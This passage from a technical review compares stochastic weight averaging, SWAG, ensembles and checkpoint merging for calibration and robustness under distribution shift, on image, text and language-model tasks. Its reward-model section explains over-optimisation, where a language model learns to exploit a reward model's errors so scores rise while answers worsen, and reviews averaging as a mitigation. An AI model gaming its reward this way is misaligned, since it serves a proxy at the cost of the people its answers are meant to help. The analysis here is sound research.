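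SWAG can't be perfectly calibrated on the worst group, where it labeled only 44.8% of comments correctly. With two possible labels, it always gives its chosen label a probability of at least 50%, so its mean confidence must exceed its accuracy by at least 5.2 percentage points, however good its approximate posterior is.

On Amazon, SWAG lowered ECE from 6.7 to 3.2 points because the model went from overconfident to underconfident, but by a smaller amount. NLL and accuracy both got worse, however, so the predictions did not improve overall.

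The Gaussian may have been too wide because the weights were still moving towards a solution when collection began. Seligmann and colleagues collected SWAG's checkpoints during the last two of three epochs on CivilComments and the last two of five on Amazon, where validation accuracy was still rising after three epochs. SWAG's variance includes any steady movement, so a weight that moves evenly from 0 to 1 during collection has a standard deviation of about 0.29, even without random fluctuations. Collecting too early would also explain the lower accuracy, because the mean would include less-trained weights. Seligmann and colleagues did not test this explanation.

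Applying SWAG only to the last layer may be a simple remedy. In another of their experiments, on Amazon, this reduced NLL from 0.815 to 0.802 and overconfidence from 6.7 to 4.8 points. Accuracy was 65.6%, about the same as for the ordinary network. The improvement was small, but the network didn't become underconfident.

### Why ensembles didn't help the text models

Deep ensembles improved the image networks but barely changed the text models. On iWildCam, an ensemble reduced NLL by 29%, compared with 2% on Amazon and 3% in the worst group of CivilComments. Averaging has almost no effect if the members of an ensemble give nearly the same predictions.

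Seligmann and colleagues suspect that the text models stayed too similar because they all started from the same pretrained weights and ended in the same basin. That can't be the whole explanation, since the members of most of their image ensembles also started from the same pretrained weights, differing only in the last layer. Shorter training is also an unlikely cause, because the CivilComments text models made about 84,000 updates, compared with about 97,000 for the iWildCam image networks.

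The size of the updates may matter more than their number. The learning rate was 0.00003 for iWildCam and 0.00001 for CivilComments. Both used Adam, an optimiser whose steps are roughly proportional to the learning rate, whatever the size of the gradient. Multiplying the learning rate by the number of updates gives a rough estimate, which suggests that the text models could move only about 30% as far as the iWildCam model. Both text datasets also use DistilBERT, so the failure might be specific to that model.

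The most accurate method on the text tasks learned a separate mean and variance for each weight in the last layer during training. Its accuracy on Amazon was 69.5%, compared with 65.5% for the ordinary network and 63.9% for SWAG. But it was overconfident by 15.4 points, more than either of them. It would be the better choice for predicting star ratings, while SWAG would be better for deciding which predictions to trust.

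### Batch normalisation and Camelyon17

Seligmann and colleagues excluded another WILDS dataset, Camelyon17, from their main comparison because most of the loss in accuracy came from batch normalisation. The task is to detect tumours in tissue images from several hospitals, and the test images come from a hospital not in the training data.

Suppose the new hospital's stain raises one signal by two standard deviations. Rescaling it with the mean and spread stored during training gives an average image a value of 2 instead of 0, an input the next layer rarely received in training. Rescaling with the mean and spread of the current batch of test images returns the average to 0.

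Computing batch-normalization statistics from the test batch eliminated the accuracy gap between familiar and new hospitals, along with most of the variation between runs, without new weights or a posterior. A method that uses test-batch statistics can therefore look more robust than one that uses stored statistics, for a reason unrelated to its weights. SWAG's usual pass through the training data doesn't help, because it adapts the statistics to the sampled weights but not to the new hospital.

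Seligmann and colleagues used batch statistics for every network with batch normalisation, so their comparisons between methods are fair in this respect. But the approach requires many images from the new source at once, so a hospital that submits one image at a time couldn't use it in this form.

### One run or several

In the WILDS evaluation, a SWAG run took 1.0 to 1.5 times as long as ordinary training. An ensemble of five takes five times as long as ordinary training, and MultiSWAG with five members takes five times as long as SWAG. At prediction time, however, SWAG needed ten passes through a network for each input, while the ensemble needed only five.

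When there is only enough computing time for one training run, SWAG usually gives better probabilities than ordinary training, and it can sometimes match an ensemble's NLL. On the most severely damaged CIFAR-10 images, for example, SWAG's NLL was 0.927 and the deep ensemble's was 0.937. The ensemble was 3.7 points more accurate, so SWAG's advantage came entirely from confidence. On iWildCam, SWAG also came close to the ensemble on the main score, which gives rare and common species equal weight (0.302 against 0.312, with overlapping margins of error).

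With five training runs, a deep ensemble is usually a better choice than SWAG for images. On the three image classification tasks in WILDS, the ensemble reduced NLL by 21% to 37% relative to ordinary training, while SWAG's results ranged from a 13% reduction to a 5% increase. The ensemble also raised accuracy by 3 to 4 points on all three tasks. However, it had an advantage because it received at least three times as much training. Seligmann and colleagues did not test ensembles of two or three ordinary networks, which would be closer to SWAG in compute.

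A separate question is whether sampling still helps when several training runs are available, as in MultiSWAG. In an early test by Maddox and colleagues, using PreResNet-164 on unshifted CIFAR-100 images, an ensemble of three SWAG runs had an NLL of 0.618, lower than the 0.648 of an ensemble of five SGD networks. However, at the usual 30 draws per run, the SWAG ensemble needs 90 forward passes per prediction instead of five. The comparison also leaves out temperature scaling.

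Wilson and Izmailov found a similar advantage on CIFAR-10 images with increasing amounts of blur. With few training runs, MultiSWAG had a lower NLL than a deep ensemble at every level of blur, but with many runs its NLL was clearly lower only when the blur was strong.

On WILDS, MultiSWAG had a lower NLL than the deep ensemble on iWildCam and FMoW but a higher one on RxRx1. On iWildCam it also had the best main score of all the methods tested, 0.337. Seligmann and colleagues conclude that adding SWAG or dropout to an ensemble of image models improves it only slightly, so someone with a fixed training budget would usually do better to train another member before adding either method to each one.

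### When the ensemble is already large

Jordahn and colleagues also tested how the value of sampling changes with the size of the ensemble. They took the networks from their single-run comparison and combined between two and 20 of them at random, with or without a SWAG Gaussian around each. The table shows the average ranks, from 1 (best) to 5, on ordinary test data for three of their five methods:

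| Networks combined | Log-likelihood: ordinary | Log-likelihood: SWA | Log-likelihood: SWAG | ECE: ordinary | ECE: SWAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 | 3.5 | 1.4 | 4.1 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 4.1 | 2.9 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 1.9 | 3.4 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 2.9 | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| 20 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 3.1 | 2.2 | 3.2 |

SWAG has much better log-likelihood than ordinary ensembles at the smallest ensemble sizes, but loses this lead somewhere between five and ten networks. On ECE, the two are level with two networks, and ordinary ensembles are clearly better from five. Every method improves as its ensemble grows, but ordinary ensembles improve faster, so sampling around each member eventually becomes a disadvantage.

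One likely reason is that averaging over separate runs already lowers confidence. Suppose a single network is 97% confident and 90% accurate. Sampling that lowers its confidence to 90% would make it well calibrated. An ensemble of such networks might already be 92% confident and 92% accurate, so the same amount of sampling would make it underconfident. Jordahn and colleagues fitted the Gaussians before combining the networks, so the Gaussians' widths could not depend on the size of the ensemble. Using a narrower Gaussian for each network might preserve more of the benefit of sampling.

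SWA, which averages weights without sampling, degraded less. Ensembles of ten or more SWA networks ranked above MultiSWAG on log-likelihood, and on the molecular data they beat it outright. They also need only one forward pass per member, whereas Jordahn and colleagues drew 200 weight samples in total for each MultiSWAG prediction.

The ranking of the methods changed again on unfamiliar data. Jordahn and colleagues tested the image networks on pictures of house numbers and on the other CIFAR dataset, the review models on sentences from financial news, and the molecular models on a different collection of molecules. Ensembles with a distribution around each member did slightly better than ordinary ensembles on these tests, but often did worse on familiar data.

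The corrupted CIFAR-10 images give an idea of how severe the shift has to be before this exchange pays off. Seligmann and colleagues report these NLLs:

| Damage to the images | Deep ensemble | MultiSWAG |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.174 | 0.258 |
| Level 1 | 0.305 | 0.383 |
| Level 3 | 0.518 | 0.556 |
| Level 5 | 0.937 | 0.841 |

The deep ensemble has the lower NLL until the damage reduces its accuracy by about a fifth. Wilson and Izmailov instead found MultiSWAG ahead at every level of blur when it had few members. The difference may come from the width of the Gaussians, since in the later study MultiSWAG was already underconfident by 10 points on undamaged images. A temperature fitted on ordinary validation data could correct much of that error, but neither comparison shows whether MultiSWAG would then keep its advantage on the most damaged images.

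## What does checkpoint averaging do for language models?

Few developers can afford to train a large language model several times to build an ensemble, but they save many checkpoints during a single run. Averaging these checkpoints, which developers call checkpoint merging, raises benchmark scores while the learning rate is high, mainly because it has much the same effect as lowering the rate. The evidence on shifted data comes from later stages of training. In one study of fine-tuned models, averaging improved accuracy on unfamiliar questions but made the model far more overconfident, and sampling from SWAG removed most of the added overconfidence.

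### How merging imitates learning-rate decay

A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Pretraining fits its weights to trillions of tokens. Many developers keep the learning rate constant for most of pretraining and lower it near the end.

Tian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *WSM*, show that merging can stand in for this final decay. Suppose training starts from weights θ₀ and saves four checkpoints. Let g₁ to g₄ be the total updates between one checkpoint and the next, each of which may cover thousands of steps:

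θ₁ = θ₀ − g₁

θ₂ = θ₀ − g₁ − g₂

θ₃ = θ₀ − g₁ − g₂ − g₃

θ₄ = θ₀ − g₁ − g₂ − g₃ − g₄

All four checkpoints include g₁, but only the last includes g₄. The mean is therefore

θ₀ − (g₁ + 0.75 g₂ + 0.5 g₃ + 0.25 g₄)

Later updates count for less, as they would if the learning rate had fallen in equal steps to a quarter of its original value.

Averaging checkpoints with unequal weights imitates other learning rate schedules. Each update i gets the weight wᵢ if the checkpoint that follows it has a share of wᵢ − wᵢ₊₁ in the average, and the last checkpoint has a share equal to the last update's weight. For example, update weights of 1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 require checkpoint shares of 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1.

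The algebra is exact for the updates that took place, but a falling learning rate would have produced different updates. For example, a single weight with loss ½θ², no gradient noise, a starting value of 1 and a constant learning rate of 0.5 moves to 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.0625 over four steps, with a mean of 0.234. If the rate instead falls from 0.5 to 0.375, 0.25 and 0.125, the weight ends at 0.205. The smaller steps leave it further from the minimum than the constant rate would, so the later gradients are larger. Tian and colleagues ignore this dependence between updates and the optimiser's memory of earlier gradients, which a real decay would also change.

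### Does merging beat a real decay?

Tian and colleagues tested the idea on Ling-mini, a model with 16.3 billion weights that uses 1.4 billion of them for each token. They trained it on 10.2 trillion tokens at a constant learning rate, then continued for 400 billion tokens of higher-quality text in two branches. One lowered the learning rate along a square-root curve. The other kept it constant, saved a checkpoint every 25 billion tokens and merged the latest ones.

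| Method | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|
| Learning-rate decay | 62.67 |
| Merging with EMA weights | 63.01 |
| Merging with equal weights | 63.95 |
| Merging with weights that imitate the square-root decay | 64.06 |

The equal-weight merge beat the decay by 1.3 points, and by 1.2 points after identical supervised fine-tuning of both models. But Tian and colleagues report the checkpoint with the highest average score for each method, so they selected and evaluated the models on the same benchmarks. They also tried merges of several lengths, which gave merging more chances to produce a high score.

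The merged model answered more benchmark questions correctly but had a slightly worse language-modelling loss (average negative log-likelihood per token), 0.697 against 0.675. This means it assigned somewhat lower probabilities to ordinary text. Tian and colleagues interpret the combination as a sign of better generalisation, though they don't test that explanation separately.

In another experiment, they varied how many checkpoints they merged within a stretch of 80 billion tokens. A single checkpoint scored 60.33, a merge of two scored 62.77, and merges of four, eight and sixteen scored between 63.36 and 63.78, so merging more than four added little. Combining merging with decay, in either order, brought no further gain.

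NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports a larger test, on a model with 120 billion weights trained on 25 trillion tokens. The learning rate stayed constant until 20 trillion tokens and then fell. NVIDIA merged the checkpoints from the latest 125, 250 or 500 billion tokens and kept whichever merge scored best across 12 benchmarks. While the learning rate was constant, the best merge beat the latest ordinary checkpoint by 2 to 4 points. The gap narrowed as the rate fell, and the two scored nearly the same by the end of training.

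We would expect this pattern if merging and learning-rate decay remove the same noise. Ajroldi and colleagues had seen the same pattern in smaller networks, where averaging added little once the learning rate had fallen. Choosing the best of three merges also makes the 2-to-4-point gain look somewhat larger than it would with a fixed merge.

In NVIDIA's experiments with a smaller model of 30 billion weights, the length of the decay seemed to matter. Merging beat a real decay when both covered about 500 billion tokens, but not when they covered 1 or 1.5 trillion, possibly because older checkpoints lack more of what the model learned later. NVIDIA still chose a merge of checkpoints spanning 500 billion tokens as the final pretrained model, so merging remained useful even with a full decay.

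### Measuring progress without stopping

Merging also lets developers see how good a model would be if they ended training at a given point. Without it, they have to branch off a separate learning-rate decay run for each measurement. NVIDIA estimates that merging could save around 4 trillion tokens of such runs, or 16% of its pretraining compute.

In *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early*, Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) train models to handle longer texts at a constant learning rate. They average the last four checkpoints only for evaluation, and training continues from the unmerged weights. Across 25 training budgets for a model with 245 million weights (not counting its word embeddings), the averages closely matched separate runs in which the learning rate decayed linearly. Single checkpoints did worse, and their scores varied more. This let them fit a curve to the results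 of early averages and predict how a larger model would improve with up to about 100 billion more tokens.

### Moving beyond the average

An average cancels noise, but it also lags behind. If training moves the weights steadily in one direction, the mean of ten checkpoints saved 1,000 steps apart lies 4,500 steps behind the newest. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Extra-Merge*, try to make up this distance. They picture the loss as a narrow valley with a gently sloping floor: SGD bounces between the walls, and averaging brings the weights down to the floor. Their method then continues along it:

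1. Compute a series of merged checkpoints, each from a slightly later stretch of training.
2. Find the direction in which the last four merged checkpoints vary most.
3. Step forward from the newest one in that direction, and stop when the validation loss rises above its starting value.
4. Keep the point with the lowest loss.

The method needs no new gradients. In the reported pretraining runs, on models with up to 2 billion weights, it gave lower validation loss than merging alone, including after the learning rate had fallen and merging alone no longer had an advantage.

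Zhou and colleagues find that a single direction accounts for over 94% of the variation among five successive merged checkpoints, and treat this as a sign of steady progress. But each merged checkpoint averages eight sets of weights and shares seven of them with the next. Even if the original weights took independent random steps of equal size in a very high-dimensional space, this overlap alone would produce a figure of about 96%. The lower validation loss is much better evidence that the direction is useful.

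On Pythia-12B, a public model with 12 billion weights, the gains were small. The latest checkpoint averaged 56.88% on four benchmarks, the equal-weight merge 57.07% and Extra-Merge 57.47%. For this test, Zhou and colleagues used the average benchmark score to guide the search, so some of Extra-Merge's 0.4-point lead over the equal-weight merge may come from fitting those benchmarks.

### Averaging during training

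The Schedule-Free optimiser removes the need for learning-rate decay. It computes gradients at a blend of the current weights and their running mean. *ScheduleFree+* (Defazio, 2026) adapts it to larger language models. An average tends to be smaller than the weights that go into it, just as the midpoint between two points on a sphere lies inside the sphere. In Defazio's runs, the average shrank to roughly half the usual size. In networks with normalisation layers, smaller weights have larger gradients, so the effective step size grew during training. ScheduleFree+ compensates by dividing the step size by a measure of the gradient's size. In long runs, it also gradually moves the point where it computes gradients closer to the average.

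The benefit depends on the length of training. With about 1,000 tokens per weight, averaging brought a model with 120 million weights to the same loss as a linear decay in 31% less training time. Defazio claims no advantage in final loss for runs with 20 to 100 tokens per weight. At 20 tokens per weight, the larger models did slightly worse with averaging than with a linear decay.

Ajroldi and colleagues found that averaging checkpoints at a constant learning rate usually did worse than decaying the learning rate, but averaging can replace decay in some language-model runs, particularly when the decay is short or the average also guides training. Adding averaging doesn't reliably help when decay has already removed most of the noise.

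### Why a higher benchmark average doesn't show robustness

A higher benchmark average after merging is not evidence of robustness to distribution shift, because the benchmarks may be close to the training data. NVIDIA's pretraining data, for example, included about 3.5 million multiple-choice questions modelled on the auxiliary training set of MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark. It also included about 15 million Python problems built from programming concepts in the HumanEval coding benchmark. Both benchmarks were among the 12 that NVIDIA used to compare merges. NVIDIA removed close copies of HumanEval problems from at least one of its other coding datasets, but new questions in a familiar format are still only a small distribution shift.

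An average score can also rise while scores on some individual tests fall. On Pythia-12B, the equal-weight merge improved the overall score but lowered accuracy on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, from 76.12% to 75.90%. Showing robustness would require separate scores on familiar and shifted data, along with a measure of confidence. The pretraining gains described here are all changes in benchmark scores or loss, and none are reported separately for the two kinds of data.

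### Fitting SWAG to a small part of a language model

Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller dataset for a particular task. Doing this with SWAG for all the weights of a 7-billion-weight model would require around 600 gigabytes for the mean, the mean square and 20 deviations. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) makes the problem much smaller. It freezes each chosen weight matrix W₀ and learns only a correction to it:

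W = W₀ + AB

If W₀ has n rows and m columns, A is n × r and B is r × m, where r is much smaller than n or m. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns and r = 8, A and B together hold 65,536 numbers, while W₀ holds 16.8 million.

SWAG then treats the entries of all the A and B matrices as its weight vector. It collects their values during fine-tuning, fits the usual Gaussian, draws new values from it and adds the resulting corrections to the frozen model. The Gaussian therefore does not measure uncertainty in the pretrained weights.

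SWAG averages A and B separately, but the product of their averages differs from the average of their products. As with the two weights of the apple classifier, the difference is tiny within one basin but can be large between separate runs. MultiSWAG avoids this by averaging the runs' predictions.

### Results on familiar questions

Onal, Flöge and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Stochastic Weight Averaging for Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation of Large Language Models*, tested this approach on LLaMA-2-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights. They fine-tuned it separately on four multiple-choice datasets, three of science questions (OpenBookQA, ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge) and CommonsenseQA. They applied LoRA with r = 8 to parts of the attention layers and to the output layer.

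SWA and SWAG used a constant learning rate, set to half the maximum rate of ordinary fine-tuning. SWAG drew 15 sets of adapter weights, and the ensembles and MultiSWAG used five runs each. The Laplace approximation, another baseline, fits a Gaussian around ordinary fine-tuned weights using the curvature of the loss. Its scores come from earlier work by Yang and colleagues, who did not test it on CommonsenseQA. All results are averages over three repetitions, with ECE in percentage points:

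| Dataset | Measure | Ordinary | Ensemble | SWA | SWAG | MultiSWAG | Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | Accuracy (%) | 77.9 | 78.0 | 81.2 | 81.9 | 82.8 | 78.9 |
| | NLL | 0.68 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| | ECE | 9.1 | 9.0 | 14.9 | 4.8 | 4.7 | 6.4 |
| CommonsenseQA | Accuracy (%) | 76.2 | 76.8 | 77.0 | 77.0 | 79.2 | – |
| | NLL | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.59 | – |
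| | ECE | 6.4 | 4.5 | 14.2 | 11.0 | 4.7 | – |
| ARC-Easy | Accuracy (%) | 78.3 | 77.5 | 82.7 | 80.9 | 83.7 | 85.1 |
| | NLL | 0.68 | 0.67 | 1.06 | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| | ECE | 8.3 | 6.6 | 14.2 | 6.5 | 6.4 | 5.4 |
| ARC-Challenge | Accuracy (%) | 57.8 | 57.6 | 63.5 | 62.3 | 66.5 | 65.3 |
| | NLL | 1.14 | 1.08 | 1.87 | 1.12 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| | ECE | 30.3 | 5.3 | 27.9 | 10.9 | 4.9 | 7.4 |

SWA raised accuracy on every dataset, by 0.8 to 5.7 points, but its NLL was 29% to 64% worse than that of ordinary fine-tuning. Sampling with SWAG kept most of the accuracy gain and brought NLL back to roughly the original level. (The ordinary model's ECE of 30.3 on ARC-Challenge has a standard error of 19.4, so it shouldn't count for much.)

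The increase in overconfidence is surprising, because SWA usually lowered NLL in the image experiments. The constant-rate phase, rather than averaging, may have made the model both more accurate and more overconfident. The table has no unaveraged checkpoint from that phase, so we can't tell how much of either change comes from averaging.

Ordinary ensembles barely helped, and they had also failed to help the DistilBERT models in the WILDS tests. MultiSWAG had the best NLL of the methods Onal and colleagues ran themselves, but MultiSWA, which combines five averaged models without sampling, had nearly the same accuracy. Onal and colleagues conclude that the accuracy gain comes from combining SWA with several runs, while sampling improves calibration.

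### Results on shifted questions

Onal and colleagues tested the models fine-tuned on OpenBookQA under distribution shift, using questions from ARC and from the law and computer-science parts of MMLU. ARC is the milder shift because, like OpenBookQA, it contains science questions.

| Test data | Measure | Ordinary | Ensemble | SWA | SWAG | MultiSWAG | Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | Accuracy (%) | 60.2 | 60.6 | 66.5 | 64.6 | 67.4 | 78.5 |
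| | NLL | 0.96 | 0.96 | 1.43 | 1.02 | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| | ECE | 4.9 | 4.9 | 19.6 | 7.4 | 3.8 | 6.2 |
| ARC-Challenge | Accuracy (%) | 50.7 | 50.4 | 56.0 | 53.5 | 56.8 | 69.2 |
| | NLL | 1.15 | 1.15 | 1.84 | 1.28 | 1.05 | 0.90 |
| | ECE | 10.9 | 11.5 | 27.8 | 15.5 | 8.2 | 8.8 |
| MMLU law | Accuracy (%) | 34.4 | 34.0 | 40.4 | 40.1 | 42.5 | 37.3 |
| | NLL | 1.40 | 1.40 | 2.39 | 1.64 | 1.42 | 1.74 |
| | ECE | 15.2 | 15.8 | 33.1 | 20.1 | 13.9 | 24.7 |
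| MMLU computer science | Accuracy (%) | 42.8 | 43.4 | 46.2 | 44.1 | 46.1 | 45.1 |
| | NLL | 1.29 | 1.29 | 2.56 | 1.60 | 1.37 | 1.35 |
| | ECE | 11.4 | 12.4 | 35.3 | 20.7 | 15.4 | 15.8 |

SWA improved accuracy by 3.4 to 6.3 points on the four shifted test sets, compared with 3.3 points on OpenBookQA itself. But its confidence was much too high. If SWA was overconfident throughout, its mean confidence on the law questions was about 74%, and its accuracy was only 40%.

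Sampling removed 76% to 87% of the NLL that SWA added, but SWAG still had worse NLL and ECE than ordinary fine-tuning on all four shifted test sets. SWAG was better on both metrics on OpenBookQA, so a developer who looked only at familiar questions would have expected an improvement that disappeared under shift.

MultiSWAG was more accurate than ordinary fine-tuning everywhere and had better NLL on ARC, but slightly worse NLL on MMLU. Overall, its calibration was about as good as the ordinary model's. Onal and colleagues claim in their abstract that MultiSWAG is more robust to distribution shift, but their results support this much better for accuracy than for confidence.

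On the law questions, none of the methods gave useful probabilities. MMLU questions have four options, so a model that gives each option 25% has an NLL of ln 4, or 1.39. Every method in the table did worse than this, even though they all picked the right answer more often than chance. Temperature scaling could have made the predictions less extreme, but the comparison doesn't include it.

The Laplace approximation had far higher accuracy on ARC, most likely because Yang and colleagues began with a better fine-tuned model. The approximation is centred on ordinary fine-tuned weights, so its accuracy should be close to that model's. The higher accuracy is therefore probably weak evidence about the approximate posterior.

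Onal and colleagues also tested whether prediction entropy could separate OpenBookQA questions from the shifted ones. They used the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a random shifted question has higher entropy than a random OpenBookQA question. An AUROC of 0.5 means that entropy separates the two no better than chance.

| Shifted questions | Ordinary | Ensemble | SWAG | MultiSWAG |
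|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| MMLU law | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| MMLU computer science | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.78 |

A single SWAG run was worse than ordinary fine-tuning in every row, so sampling around one solution did not help the model recognise unfamiliar questions. Ensembles did best on three of the four shifted sets. This is odd, because the ensemble's NLL was identical to the ordinary model's on all four and on OpenBookQA, which suggests that their predictions were very similar.

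### Making the adapters smaller still

Even with LoRA, a full covariance matrix is large. The 65,536 adapter numbers for one 4,096 × 4,096 matrix would need about 4.3 billion covariance entries. *Bayesian Fine-tuning in Projected Subspaces* reduces this by learning a small matrix R between two fixed ones:

W = W₀ + ARB

The method computes A and B in advance, by default from the directions in which the pretrained matrix W₀ is strongest, and trains only R. With r = 8, R has 64 entries and its full covariance has 4,096. The paper fits the posterior over R with either SWAG or a Laplace approximation, and finds that a covariance of rank two is often enough in this small space, whereas the original LoRA weights need a higher rank.

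The paper reports better calibration and accuracy with limited computation. However, fixing A and B also fixes the directions in which the sampled models can differ. If shifted questions depend on a direction that A and B leave out, all the samples will respond alike and their agreement will look like confidence. A different choice of A and B can change which directions are included, and the paper compares four choices, one of which takes the fine-tuning data into account.

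### Reward models and the shift that training creates

Developers often train a language model further with a reward model, a second network that scores its answers. The reward model learns from pairs of answers in which a person or another model has marked the better one. It usually predicts that answer a is better than answer b with probability σ(r(a) − r(b)), where r is the score it gives each answer.

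The language model then learns to earn higher scores, and its answers become less like those the reward model was trained on. The training itself causes this shift, unlike the shift from a new hospital or camera, and it pushes the model towards answers that the reward model overrates. Over-optimisation occurs when the score keeps rising but the answers stop improving or get worse.

A simple calculation shows why averaging might help, and why it matters what one averages. Suppose a language model writes 16 answers and keeps the one with the highest score. The answers' true quality varies with a standard deviation of 1, and each reward model adds an error with the same spread. The table gives the expected quality of the chosen answer, in standard deviations above the mean, for a single reward model and for the mean of four at three illustrative levels of correlation between their errors:

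| Scores used | True quality of the chosen answer | Error in its score |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Mean of four, error correlation 0.9 | 1.27 | 1.18 |
| Mean of four, error correlation 0.5 | 1.39 | 0.87 |
| Mean of four, independent errors | 1.58 | 0.39 |

Late checkpoints from one run share nearly all their training, so they are likely to resemble the second row. Separate runs should have less correlated errors, for the reasons Ramé and colleagues gave for image models. The results in the table come from averaging scores, but averaging weights should give similar results if the reward models lie in the same loss basin.

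In 2024, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues applied this idea in *WARM* ("weight averaged reward models"). They fine-tuned several reward models from the same pretrained network and averaged their weights. This is closer to DiWA than to SWA because the averaged weights come from separate runs. The result is a single network, which matters because the reward model has to score a very large number of answers.

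In a summarisation test, a language model trained with a reward model averaged from separate runs won 79.4% of comparisons against one trained with a single reward model. A control reward model, which took no part in training, measured over-optimisation. Its scores eventually fell as training continued, but weight averaging delayed the fall. The summaries had by then moved away from the reward models' training data, so this is a test under distribution shift. The result supports averaging separate runs, but it provides little evidence about averaging late checkpoints from one run.

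In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues averaged or otherwise combined the scores of several reward models. This reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it, because the language model could still exploit errors that all the reward models shared. Reward models from different pretraining runs worked better together than those that differed only in fine-tuning. Weight averaging can't easily use that variety, because networks from different pretraining runs usually lie in different loss basins.

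## Which shifts does averaging leave unsolved or make worse?

Averaging checkpoints doesn't help when all of them rely on a feature that has become misleading. When the relation between colour and label was reversed in Colored MNIST, a network averaged over one training run got 10% of the images right, the same as an ordinary network. Averaging predictions over an accurate posterior can also be far less accurate than using the MAP solution on some noisy images. SWAG probably avoids most of this problem, because its checkpoints vary little in the directions that cause it.

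### Why a shared mistake survives the average

Suppose the supermarket camera computes

score = w₁ · shape + w₂ · sticker

where each feature is +1 if it suggests an apple and −1 if it suggests a pear. The probability of "apple" is σ(score). In training the two features always agree, so the loss depends only on the sum w₁ + w₂. After the supplier swaps the sticker colours, an apple has shape +1 and sticker −1:

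| Weights | w₁ | w₂ | Score before the swap | Score after the swap | "Apple" after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint 1 | 1.0 | 2.9 | 3.9 | −1.9 | 13% |
| Checkpoint 2 | 1.1 | 3.1 | 4.2 | −2.0 | 12% |
| Checkpoint 3 | 0.9 | 3.0 | 3.9 | −2.1 | 11% |
| Mean | 1.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 | −2.0 | 12% |

Averaging removes the differences of about 0.1 between checkpoints, but the mistake comes from w₂ being much larger than w₁ in all of them. This shared error is the bias term in Ramé and colleagues' decomposition. Sampling from SWAG doesn't help either, because its draws vary only about as much as the checkpoints do. Nearly all of them classify the apple as a pear, and the averaged probability of "pear" stays at almost 90%.

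### The Colored MNIST test

Ramé and colleagues tested this on Colored MNIST, which has two labels and three domains. Colour agrees with the label on 90% of images in the first domain, on 80% in the second and on only 10% in the third. The dataset's makers also flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so a classifier that uses only the digit's shape can reach about 75%. The table gives accuracy (%) in each domain when it was held out of training:

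| Method | Colour agrees on 90% | Colour agrees on 80% | Colour agrees on 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 71.5 | 73.3 | 10.3 |
| Average over one run | 68.9 | 71.8 | 10.0 |
| Ensemble of 20 runs | 71.0 | 72.9 | 9.9 |
| DiWA, 20 runs | 69.1 | 72.6 | 10.6 |

Only the last column tests a misleading cue. In its training domains, colour predicts the label correctly 85% of the time and shape 75%, but a classifier that used colour alone would score 10% in the new domain. Every method, including the ensemble of separate runs, scores almost exactly 10%.

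In the other two columns, the training data include the domain with reversed colours, so colour is a poor guide and the networks learn shape. Weight averaging still lost up to 2.6 points, which misleading colour can't explain. A possible reason is that this small network started from random weights, so an average that begins early would include poor checkpoints.

Ramé and colleagues also tried using labels from the test domain to choose models. This raised the accuracy of ordinary training to 21.5% in the reversed domain, still far below the 50% expected from guessing, while the one-run average stayed at 10.2%. IRM and Fishr, two methods designed to find features that work in every training domain, reached 58.5% and 58.9% with the test labels, but only 10.2% and 10.1% with the usual selection on training domains. No method in the comparison handled a correlation shift this strong without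 labelled examples of it.

### When the cue disappears instead of reversing

Averaging separate runs can help if the misleading feature is merely absent. In the camera example, an apple without a sticker scores about 1, which gives the right label. The answer then depends on how much each run has learned about shape.

In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov and colleagues trained networks on Shift-MNIST, where ten added pixels reveal the label in training but not at test time. A single convolutional network, whose first layers scan the image with small filters, scored 48.6% at test time. An ensemble of ten scored 73.0%, and an average over posterior samples from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) scored 64.3%. With fully connected networks, where every unit in a layer receives every input, the single network and the ensemble both scored 88.7% and HMC scored 90.8%.

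The convolutional result suggests that the runs had learned different things besides the cue, so averaging them cancelled some errors. It is weaker evidence about SWA, because SWA's checkpoints all come from one run.

### Do networks in one basin make the same mistakes?

SWA works only if its checkpoints lie in the same loss basin. If networks in the same basin tend to use the same features, this also limits what averaging can correct.

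Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, examined this with 100 copies of the language model BERT, all fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the order of the training data and the random start of the last layer. For each pair, they measured how far the loss rises on the straight line between the two sets of weights:

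barrier = max over α of [L(αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂) − αL(θ₁) − (1 − α)L(θ₂)]

If two networks each have a loss of 0.4 and their midpoint has a loss of 0.9, the barrier between them is at least 0.5. Juneja and colleagues defined the distance between two networks as the largest barrier on any segment of the line joining them, then grouped networks that were close together.

The networks fell into two groups, the smaller with only 12 networks. The groups were almost equally accurate on ordinary validation data, at 84.4% and 83.9%. A second test used sentence pairs that share their words but not their meaning, such as "the dog scared the cat" and "the dog was scared by the cat". The larger group got 30.1% of these right and the smaller group 9.6%. Both scores are worse than guessing, but the smaller group behaved more as if a sentence were an unordered set of words. The larger group was sensitive to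 sentence structure but used a different shortcut, tending to accept any statement that appeared as a complete phrase in the first sentence.

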